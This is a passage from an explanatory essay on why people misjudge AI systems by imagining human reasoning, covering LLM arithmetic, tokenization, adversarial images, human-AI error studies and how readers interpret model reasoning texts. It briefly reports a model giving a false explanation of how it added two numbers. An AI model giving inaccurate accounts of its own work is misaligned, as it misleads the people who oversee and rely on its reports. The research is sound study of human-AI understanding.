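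The groups differ from a pupil's columns in that they work in parallel, and carrying seems to happen somewhere else. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped in the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the answer that gained most in probability was 572, not the 582 that the carry would have given. For the units in addition, the swaps produced the predicted answer in only 51% of cases in the smaller Llama 3 model and 24% in the larger one, so these groups of neurons can't be the whole mechanism.

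Some of these accounts may describe the same computation at different levels of detail. In a small exploratory check of individual neurons, Baeumel and colleagues found one in the hundreds group that responds to sums from 900 to 999, which looks like a heuristic. Most of their experiments used sums without carrying, so they may have missed whatever a model does in place of carrying when it adds numbers like 36 and 59.

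Carrying matters more in longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity, then round it to a whole digit, with some noise. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar account by Wen and colleagues, which predicts that mistakes in sums of about ten digits will tend to be off by one, because noise pushes the carry signal over a boundary. A forgotten carry also leaves a digit one too low, so here too a teacher could easily misdiagnose the mistake.

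Further evidence against the schoolbook method comes from longer numbers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a small Llama model was given extra training in arithmetic, but its accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than it had trained on, even after changes that improved how it represented numbers internally. Neural networks can learn to carry, however. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small network on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer, and found that it built an explicit representation of the carry. The paper suggests that large language models don't carry systematically because their training data never required it.

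### What image classifiers respond to

People recognise a cat in a photograph mostly by its shape, and a rater will assume that an image classifier does too. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The networks often classified these pictures by texture. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) explains how researchers came to treat this as a case of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that gives right answers on the test cases but not in general. Fur texture identifies cats well in ordinary photographs, so a test on ordinary photographs can't reveal that a network depends on it.

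Researchers disagree about how strong this preference is. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, 2026) reports a texture bias of 55.11% for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and reduces it to 29.73% by penalising the network for using local texture. If the first figure is the share of cases in which the network followed texture when texture and shape conflicted, as is usual for this kind of test, then it followed shape in nearly half of them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original finding altogether, based on controlled experiments that suppressed different kinds of feature. A rater therefore shouldn't assume either that a classifier ignores shape or that it sees as she does, and needs to find out which features the particular network uses.

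Classifiers can also respond to features that people don't notice. An adversarial image is one designed to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known example, thousands of tiny changes to a photograph of a panda make a network label it a gibbon. Many changes of this kind are too small to alter any pixel value on a monitor, so a rater comparing the two versions would see the same picture twice. Imagining how she would recognise a panda would give her no reason to expect the network to label the two versions differently.

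### Letters and tokens

Language models differ from people in their input as well as their process. A person reading "strawberry" sees ten letters, but *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) shows that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives the three tokens "str", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned which letters each token contains. The paper tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 words, and the model got a significant share wrong.

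*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that "until recently" language models couldn't tell how many r's are in "strawberry". We would doubt that an adult who couldn't count three r's could read, let alone summarise a contract, and people drew the same conclusion about language models. That inference fails for them. *CharBench* (2025) contrasts their poor performance on such simple tasks with their excellent performance on tasks that need a deep understanding of language.

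Tokenization explains only part of why models miscount letters. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) found that a model gave no meaningful counts when strings were split into tokens in the ordinary way. It counted properly only when the researchers split the strings differently and let it write out its reasoning. But *CharBench* found that accuracy across a range of models depended more on how many times the letter occurs than on how the word splits into tokens. People also make more mistakes when there is more to count, so they may share part of the difficulty.

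The way text is split into tokens also varies between models and between texts. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes four tokens in one model and nine in another. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that a token covered about 3.2 characters of English text on average but only 1.9 characters of a random string. A rater who imagines herself counting the r's doesn't meet Goldman's condition for an accurate simulation, because she has the wrong starting states, whatever the model's process is like. Rereading the prompt won't correct this, because she sees it as letters rather than tokens.

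### Where people and models are alike

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they probably have something in common with people. Lindsey and colleagues found some processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are close to what a rater would imagine. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person thinks of Texas and then of Austin. The model also activates features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered Sacramento. The model also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside these two steps.

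The same model plans its rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They had expected the model to improvise until the last word, a natural guess about a system that produces one token at a time. Somebody who imagined a human poet would have predicted the model's behavior better here than the experts did. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed them in the others.

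People and models also make some of the same mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When the smallest model answered incorrectly, it chose the wrong option most popular with students 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday situations. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models tended to get this wrong, though both did well when the soup was on the stove. People averaged 71% correct. Across problem categories, the accuracy of the model that best matched them, Gemma 4 12B, had a correlation of 0.89 with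 theirs. Studdiford and Lupyan then altered neurons inside the models and found that the match depended more on neurons sensitive to a problem's particular content than on those sensitive to its abstract structure. They conclude that people and models both reason largely by matching patterns. The conclusion about people is less secure because it rests on the similarity of their mistakes to the models', and nobody can run the same experiment on a human brain.

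The models that did best on these problems, DeepSeek-R1 (90% right) and GPT-5.2 (87%), made mistakes that were less like people's than those of Gemma 4 12B, which got 61% right. Human-like errors in a weaker model are therefore a poor reason to expect them in a stronger one.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes that people and AI models make on harder problems. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they had a language model try to edit a program for the correct rule so that it produced that answer. This worked for about half of the wrong answers from people and about half of those from models. In both groups,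 the edited programs tended to be simpler than the correct one, and some fitted only part of the examples. One program, for example, picks the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which works for the first two pairs but not the third.

LeGris and colleagues warn that such a program doesn't describe how the person or model arrived at the rule. Their figures support this warning. For a typical human error that they could explain, they found two different programs that produce it, and the answer alone can't show which one, if either, the person was following.

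In vision, other researchers have used image classifiers to predict brain activity in people and monkeys, which suggests that some internal representations are similar. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can also anticipate a classifier's mistakes. They showed 200 people 48 images that look like abstract patterns but that AlexNet, an influential early classifier, had labelled as familiar objects. For each image, participants saw the network's label and a random one from the set, and guessed which the network had given. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. They did better than chance even when the alternative was the network's own second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob that it had labelled "bagel". Another group, who weren't told about a machine, labelled each image themselves, choosing from all 48 labels,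 and 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

This is good evidence that people and the network respond to some of the same visual features. But the participants had an easier task than a rater does. They chose from a list of labels, and those asked to guess the network's answer knew that its answer to every image was surprising. A rater first has to notice that the network will misclassify an image. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda, although they argue that this may reflect the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

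People's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable too, so the model's false explanation of how it added 36 and 59 doesn't by itself make it unlike a person. Studdiford and Lupyan cite a 2013 experiment by Lupyan in which people who could state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones still often mistook 798 for odd. Many of those who got it right said that 798 was less even than 400. Someone applying only the rule would look at the 8 and ignore the other digits. Still, a pupil who says he carried the 1 can usually point to the small 1 he wrote above the tens, while no comparable written work supports the model's explanation.

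### Four kinds of similarity

It is rarely useful to ask whether an AI system thinks like a person, because the systems described above are like people in some ways and unlike them in others. A rater can get further by distinguishing four kinds of similarity:

- **Answers.** The system and a person give the same outputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the pupil both answer 95.
- **Errors.** They fail on the same problems and give the same wrong answers, as models and students often do on multiple-choice questions.
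- **Intermediate steps.** They go through the same results on the way to the answer, such as Texas on the way from Dallas to Austin.
- **Mechanism.** They use the same operations to get from one step to the next. A pupil who adds from right to left and carries has his teacher's mechanism, and Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't.

Similar answers are weak evidence of similar steps, and similar steps are weak evidence that a model and a brain carry them out the same way. An answer of 85 to 36 + 59 could come from a forgotten carry or a bad estimate, which involve different steps. The experiment with Texas and California shows that the model's answer depends on an intermediate step, but not that the model retrieves the capital of Texas the way a brain does.

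The kind of similarity to human reasoning that a rater needs from a system depends on what she has to decide. If she wants to use it for more of the same work, she only needs to know that its answers on such work are right. If she has time to check one output in ten and picks the ones she would have found difficult, she is assuming that the system tends to make mistakes where she would. A test designer who uses a model to find wrong options that will tempt students needs the model's errors to resemble students' errors, but it doesn't matter how the model arrives at them.

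If a rater wants to correct one step of a system's reasoning and expects the rest to follow, the system's intermediate steps need to be similar to her own. For example, telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to carry more carefully in arithmetic would address a step that researchers saw no evidence it takes.

Whether an AI system works out its answers the way a person does matters most when an evaluator has to predict how it will do on problems unlike any she has tested. A teacher can expect a pupil who carries correctly in three-digit sums to manage twelve digits, but the same prediction about the small Llama model would have been wrong for numbers longer than those in its training data.

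## Predicting AI success from what people find hard

A user who gives a chatbot the easy half of a job and does the hard half herself is predicting where it will fail, most likely based on where people fail. Her prediction works only if AI difficulty (how often the system fails a task) follows human difficulty (how often people fail it). Researchers have known for decades that the two can differ. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. In several experiments, people kept using human difficulty as a guide even where it was useless.

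### Forecasting ChatGPT's maths results

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, compared how hard school mathematics problems are for people and for AI. They paid adults online to solve 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, taken from the international test TIMSS. They measured a problem's human difficulty as the share of these people who got it wrong. In August 2023 they also gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5, then OpenAI's free chatbot.

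ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, and the average person got 67%. However hard people found the problems, ChatGPT failed roughly a fifth of them, including those that nearly everyone solves. Difficulty for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

Another 911 people each solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. They expected it to succeed about 90% of the time on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their estimates fell by 3.2 points for every 10-point rise in human difficulty. Yet their average estimate was 80%, very close to ChatGPT's actual score, so they would have looked well informed if they had been asked only for its overall score.

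A separate group of 222 people estimated how a randomly chosen person had done, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT. This may be because participants pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths, rather than because people only half project human difficulty onto AI. Among those judging people, the most optimistic tenth gave estimates that fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

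This kind of mistake matters when a rater checks only a tenth of a system's answers and picks the problems people find hardest. If people had done the work, she would catch about a quarter of the wrong answers, because people fail about 80% of the hardest problems but only a third of all the problems. With ChatGPT 3.5 she would catch about a tenth, the same as if she had chosen at random.

### What people infer from one answer

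Dreyfuss and Raux explain the forecasts with a model that test designers use for pupils. Each solver has a single level of ability $\theta$, each task has a difficulty $\delta$, and the probability of success $p(\theta, \delta)$ rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

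Invented figures show why this is reasonable for pupils. Suppose a strong pupil solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak pupil solves 80% and 10%. A right answer is six times as likely to come from the strong pupil if the problem is hard, but only about 1.2 times as likely if it is easy. A wrong answer is ten times as likely to come from the weak pupil if the problem is easy, but only about twice as likely if it is hard.

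Projection enters when people apply this model to an AI system with the wrong difficulties. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as

$$\tilde{\delta}^A = \lambda\,\delta^H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^A$$

where $\delta^H$ is human difficulty, $\delta^A$ is AI difficulty and $\lambda$ is the degree of projection. Someone with $\lambda = 0$ knows what the system finds hard. Someone with $\lambda = 1$ has substituted what people find hard.

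To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux asked 809 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved a certain hard problem, showed them its answer to a different problem, and asked again. After seeing a success, people raised their estimates by about 13 points more if the problem was hard for humans than if it was easy. After seeing a failure, they lowered their estimates more if the problem was easy, but only by about 5 points. Neither distinction was justified for ChatGPT 3.5, which was no less likely to fail a problem that everyone solves than any other.

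Vafa and colleagues collected their 18,972 examples of human generalisation in a survey that covers many more subjects. Its questions came from two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and chemistry to tracking players on a football team. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw a model's answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise, and used it to choose more such pairs as the survey went on.

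People in the survey reacted more to mistakes than to right answers. When Vafa and colleagues applied BERT to 10,000 random pairs, it predicted an average 46% chance that a person would revise their view after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one of their examples, a model's correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change anyone's view of whether it can answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to. The pupil model predicts this difference, though Vafa and colleagues warn that such readings of single examples don't always hold.

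Strange mistakes can also put people off a system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to the closest prepared question and displays an answer that the site's staff have checked. When it goes wrong, it typically gives good advice about something else. If a user asks which car seat to buy, for instance, it might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person who misunderstood the question could conceivably give the first.

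The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations and found five pairs in which two users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, one more reasonable than the other. Parents rated how useful the answers were and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in that way. Then 905 current or expecting parents each read three useful conversations and two useless ones. Half of these parents saw the reasonable mistakes and half saw the unreasonable ones.

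Unreasonable mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second. That is only about 6 people and 15 people, so the evidence on actual use is limited.

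Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people inferred too much from Dewey's strange mistakes, because Dewey measures similarity differently from a person and answers most questions well. The experiment clearly shows that people reacted to the strangeness, but it is weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so. A chatbot that answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food might well be worse in general than one that confuses two questions about car seats. Testing this would require comparing many chatbots.

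### When a better model gives worse results

Developers usually measure a model on a fixed set of questions. In the notation of Vafa and colleagues, let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(x)$ be the share of question $x$ in the test. The model's score is then

$$\sum_x p(x)\, t(x, f(x))$$

In use, people choose which questions to give to which model. If $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of question $x$ among those that a person gives to model $f$, its performance in use is

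$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

A better model gets more questions right, which raises $t$. But it may also lead people to ask it different questions, which changes $h$, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. It is at least as good as the weaker model on every question, so it can't score lower on any fixed test. A user tries both. She sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic and uses it for nothing else, so everything it gives her is right. She sees the stronger one solve a hard calculus problem, concludes that it can do maths, and uses it for all three topics. If they come up equally often, its performance is

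$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The stronger model still gives her more right answers in total. Out of 300 questions, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong, while the weaker model gets 100 right and she has to handle the other 200 some other way. If we count those 200 as neither a gain nor a loss, the stronger model leaves her worse off only when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

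To take account of this, Vafa and colleagues give a wrong answer a weight $\alpha$ relative to a right one. A user who thinks the model will be right with probability $b$ should use it when $b \geq \alpha(1-b)$, or equivalently when

$$b \geq \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

If right and wrong answers matter equally, she should use the model whenever she is at least 50% confident. If a wrong answer is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, she needs to be at least 99% confident.

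Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's beliefs about them matched their actual results. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. With a 50% threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came last with 0.466. With a 99% threshold, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

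That reversal is small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from estimated beliefs rather than from people using the models. When wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt the model, on average, on the questions it will get wrong. So people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and they would have given Alpaca nearly the same chance on its own mistakes. The figures support the more modest claim that people could foresee GPT-4's mistakes no better than those of a far weaker model. That still weighs against the hope that better models would be easier to use safely.

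An experiment in which people had to divide up work gives better evidence that they extend their trust too far. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 participants two sets of maths problems. People solve 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solves 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 practice problems one by one, either to a person or to the AI, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. Then they decided who should do ten problems of each type.

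The best decision is to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which yields 14.4 right answers out of 20 on average. Using the AI for everything yields 13.2. In the researchers' model, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI never settles on dividing the work. If she sees the AI beat people on hard problems, she infers that it is more able and therefore better at the easy ones too.

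For half the participants, the researchers called the AI "Morgan", gave it a human-like logo, and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them. For the others, they called it a "black box" and avoided comparing it to a person. Of those who worked with Morgan, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of those who worked with the black box. The share who divided the work correctly was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

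In an earlier run with 309 people, those who worked with the black box were also less likely to use the AI for everything, but they were no more likely to make the best decision. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants had misjudged how hard the two sets were for people, so in the second run the researchers labelled the sets as grade-school and high-school problems. The finding that a less human presentation leads to better decisions therefore depends on the second run, which was smaller. Most people in both groups in that run found the right division after 60 practice problems, so people can learn from results despite projection.

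### Expecting a system to choose as people do

When an AI agent invests money or makes a donation for someone, the right choice often depends only on what that person would want. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can predict what a model will choose in such cases. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions involving small amounts of real money, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then predicted the average choice of a chatbot making the same decisions for a busy user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%. They saw the chatbot's instructions but didn't know that it was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

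| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 |

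In all four decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection, and measure it by relative prediction accuracy. With $\bar{P}$ for the average prediction, $\bar{Y}$ for GPT-4o's average choice and $\bar{X}$ for people's average choice, it is

$$\hat{r} = 1 - \frac{|\bar{P}-\bar{Y}|}{|\bar{P}-\bar{Y}| + |\bar{P}-\bar{X}|}$$

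A value of 1 means that people predicted GPT-4o's choices perfectly, and a value of 0 means that they predicted it would choose exactly as people do. For the gift of tokens, the prediction was 17.2 away from GPT-4o's choices and 4.4 away from people's choices, which gives 0.20, the highest value across the nine decisions. The lowest was 0.08.

Because the measure uses only distances, it can make predictions look slightly better than they were. For example, GPT-4o was far more cautious than people with the 100-token bet, but people expected it to be a little bolder than themselves. Their predictions scored 0.15 even though they had adjusted in the wrong direction.

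He and colleagues also found self-projection, meaning that people expected GPT-4o to choose as they would themselves. Someone who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than another participant did expected GPT-4o to give about 3.5 tokens more. The effect appeared in all nine decisions, with slopes between 0.15 and 0.49. To test whether people were just repeating their own remembered answers, the researchers also asked them to predict a tenth decision, a gift out of 200 tokens, which none of them had made. Those who had been generous in the other gift decisions predicted a larger gift. How much they had bet on the risky options was much less closely related to their prediction.

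People also project their own choices onto each other. In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict the average choices of other people, and on average self-projection onto GPT-4o was 0.87 times as strong as self-projection onto people. But the predictions about people were far more accurate. Participants expected others to give away 23.9 tokens out of 100, and the real average was 20.1. Self-projection adds little error to a group's average prediction about people, because generous members guess too high and selfish ones too low, and the errors roughly cancel. When the group predicts GPT-4o's choices, the errors still cancel, but the average prediction is close to the average human choice, which differs from GPT-4o's.

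Experience with AI didn't help. People who used AI tools at least two days a week and people who paid for a subscription projected themselves about as much as others did, and neither group predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. People who had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude projected slightly more than those who hadn't. However, participants reported their own experience and got no feedback on their predictions during the study. Everyday use also rarely shows people how a chatbot would divide 100 tokens with a stranger. The results are good evidence that ordinary use doesn't stop people from projecting, but little evidence about whether practice with feedback would.

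When people project onto a system's choices, improving the system can leave them worse off, as in the calculus example. He and colleagues prove this in a mathematical model. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a user notices only a fifth of a system's deviation from what she wants, and her own choices are typically off by 10 when she doesn't study the problem. If the system is off by 51, it seems to her to be off by 10.2, so she doesn't use it. If the developer then improves it until it is off by 49, it seems to be off by 9.8, and she hands over decisions that she would have made much better herself.

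### When people don't use themselves as the model

An earlier experiment partly contradicts these results. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and their partner's, who was either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose human and AI partners with similar accuracy in each topic. Two-thirds of the participants learned both true scores after every set.

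Without this feedback, people expected a human partner to outscore them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI partner to outscore them by 3.0. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for a human partner but gave an AI partner about the same score as before. If they had been projecting their own difficulties onto both partners, they would have lowered both estimates.

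Kelly and colleagues then tested this with item response theory, the kind of model that Dreyfuss and Raux borrowed. In it, a score on a set of questions depends on $a - d$, the solver's ability minus the set's difficulty. In the best-fitting version for human partners, people assume that their partner finds the same sets hard as they do but has a different level of ability. The best-fitting version for AI partners used neither the person's own ability nor their own sense of difficulty, though it fit only slightly better than the other version.

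Both findings may be correct, because the tasks differ. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Syria may assume that a computer can look it up, whereas a hard maths problem seems hard for anyone who has to work it out. The sets of 12 questions also probably varied less in difficulty than single maths problems do, which would make projection harder to detect. No direct evidence supports either explanation. Still, Kelly and colleagues' results count against the idea that people always use themselves as a model for AI.

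Their participants made a different mistake. They expected an AI system that was good at one topic to be good at the others, far more than they expected this of a person, although true scores varied across topics in much the same way for both. Feedback only partly corrected this, and by the sixteenth set people still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate humans. The mistake seems to come more from a false theory about machines than from simulation. It affects a rater in much the same way as projecting difficulty, because in both cases she will trust good results in one area as evidence about areas she hasn't tested.

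### Old experiments and current models

All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and most used artificial tasks such as exam questions, trivia and token games. The parenting study is the main exception. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite some evidence from professional work, a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 made management consultants less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

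Newer models don't necessarily make the findings about people obsolete. The researchers expect self-projection to keep causing errors, since people who want different things and predict their own preferences can't all be right about the same system. They are less sure that anthropomorphic projection will, because future models may choose more as people expect. Results varied even among models of the same period. Predictions tended to be closer to the choices of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash than to those of their larger counterparts, and in a few cases they were closer to the model's choice than to people's.

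*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that human difficulty is still a poor guide to AI difficulty. It tested 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on eight tasks that economists use to make people exert effort. Each model saw a picture of the task and made 20 attempts. Every model added three numbers of up to three digits correctly every time. On average, though, the models counted the zeros in a 15-by-10 table correctly only 27% of the time, and copied a string of nine special characters correctly 37% of the time. Counting zeros is tedious, but most people who can add three-digit numbers can also do it.

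A small sudoku was the hardest task, at 25%, and many people would find it hard too, so the order of difficulty for models isn't simply the reverse of the order for people. Belotti and colleagues didn't measure how often people fail these tasks, so the comparison with human difficulty rests on common sense. They also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, and marked longer ones wrong. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the limit rather than a lack of ability.

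The best models did much better than the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly in 85% of its attempts and copied the special characters correctly in 75%, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the sudokus. Belotti and colleagues expect new models to do better still. But a higher success rate doesn't by itself make the remaining failures easier to predict. If a system is right 98% of the time on every kind of question, a user who needs to be 99% sure of an answer can't rely on it unless she has another way to tell which answers are wrong.

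On other tasks, human difficulty still helps predict where some recent models will do poorly. On Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems, a user who expected Gemma 4 12B to do poorly where people do would have been mostly right, but she would have been right less often about the stronger DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2.

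## Reading the reasoning text a model writes

A rater who can read a model's reasoning text still has to imagine part of how the model reached its answer. She can follow the written steps as she would follow a pupil's working, but she has to work out which steps the answer depended on and whether the text leaves out anything that influenced it.

### Which sentence mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning text affect what it writes later. They had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths word problems. They then deleted one sentence from a reasoning text and had the model regenerate a later sentence, the target. If the new version meant something clearly different, they counted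 the target as dependent on the deleted sentence.

In symbols, let $q$ be the problem, $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$ the sentences before the target $s_t$, and $M$ the next sentence the model writes. Then $s_t$ depends on an earlier sentence $s_c$ when

$$M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new versions on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and excluded the scores in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

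Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning text up to the target, and four marked sentences. The target depended on exactly one of the four. As a clue, participants also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. The best performers earned a bonus.

They chose the right sentence 29% of the time, against 25% by chance, and nobody got more than 48%. Participants with a scientific background did no better than the rest, and neither did those who used AI often or spent longer on a question. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was right 40% of the time. (The abstract says 42%, even in the second version of the paper, but no number of right answers out of 25 comes to 42%.)

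Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The second figure is below chance, so people picked sentences that made no difference more often than they would have by guessing. It is less certain that Qwen3's texts are harder to read in general, because each figure rests on only about 25 questions, and the statistical test allowed for differences between participants but not between questions.

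### Dependence on wording

In one problem, a man buys 16 glasses, and every second glass is discounted. The model calculates a total of \$64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on the sentence that calculates the discounted price, but it depended on the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that opening, the model stated the total instead of questioning it.

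No sensible reader would have picked that sentence, and it seems odd to say that the model relied on it the way an argument relies on a premise. The result may be due to how Levy and colleagues generated the text. They had the model always take the most probable next token, so that a changed sentence could not be due to chance, but this also magnifies small effects. Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 51% and "Therefore" 49%. Deleting almost any earlier words could make "Therefore" more probable and produce a completely different sentence. In the test, this counts the same as a drop in the probability of "Wait" from 99% to 1%.

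The test can also miss a fact that the model uses if the fact appears in more than one place. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to get Charleston's. Most participants chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Their logic was sound, but the question and a later sentence also give that fact, so deleting one copy made no difference. Deleting "Seattle has 20 sheep" did make a difference, although the question gives that fact too. For technical reasons, the researchers never asked about the sentence immediately before the target, where a reader would often see the clearest connection.

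People sometimes recognized that a target depended on an earlier result. In a problem about a dance class, most saw that the model would not have gone on to calculate 25% of 16 without the sentence saying that 16 students remained.

The experiment is good evidence that people can't predict which sentences will affect a model's next sentence, even with a clue. A rater who says that a model doubted its answer because it had noticed a problem with the discount is making that kind of prediction with little to support it. The experiment is much weaker evidence that readers misunderstand which ideas an answer rests on. To test that, researchers would have to run the model many times and see whether the final answer changes.

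### A step's effect on the final answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did run the models many times. They measured the importance of a step by how much it changes the probability of the final answer. Let $s$ be the problem together with everything the model has written so far, and $a$ the step it writes next. $V(s)$ is the probability that the model, continuing from $s$, ends with the answer it gave in the original run. $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability once $a$ is in place. The step's importance, which researchers in reinforcement learning call its advantage, is

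$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the original answer.

In their example, a model working on a competition geometry problem twice writes that it may have made an error. The first time, it proposes to recheck the problem setup, and the probability of its correct final answer doesn't change. Later it proposes to recheck the coordinates of one point, where it finds a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52% to about 94%, so the advantage of that step is 0.42. Both sentences look like routine checking, and a reader would have no obvious reason to treat one as the turning point.

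Fifty runs give only a rough estimate, which will often be off by 7 points if the true probability is 52%. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts rather than single jumps, and called a step consequential if they could be 95% confident that it had moved the probability by more than 10 points. Only 1.8% of steps were consequential in a test set of maths answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its long "thinking" mode switched off.

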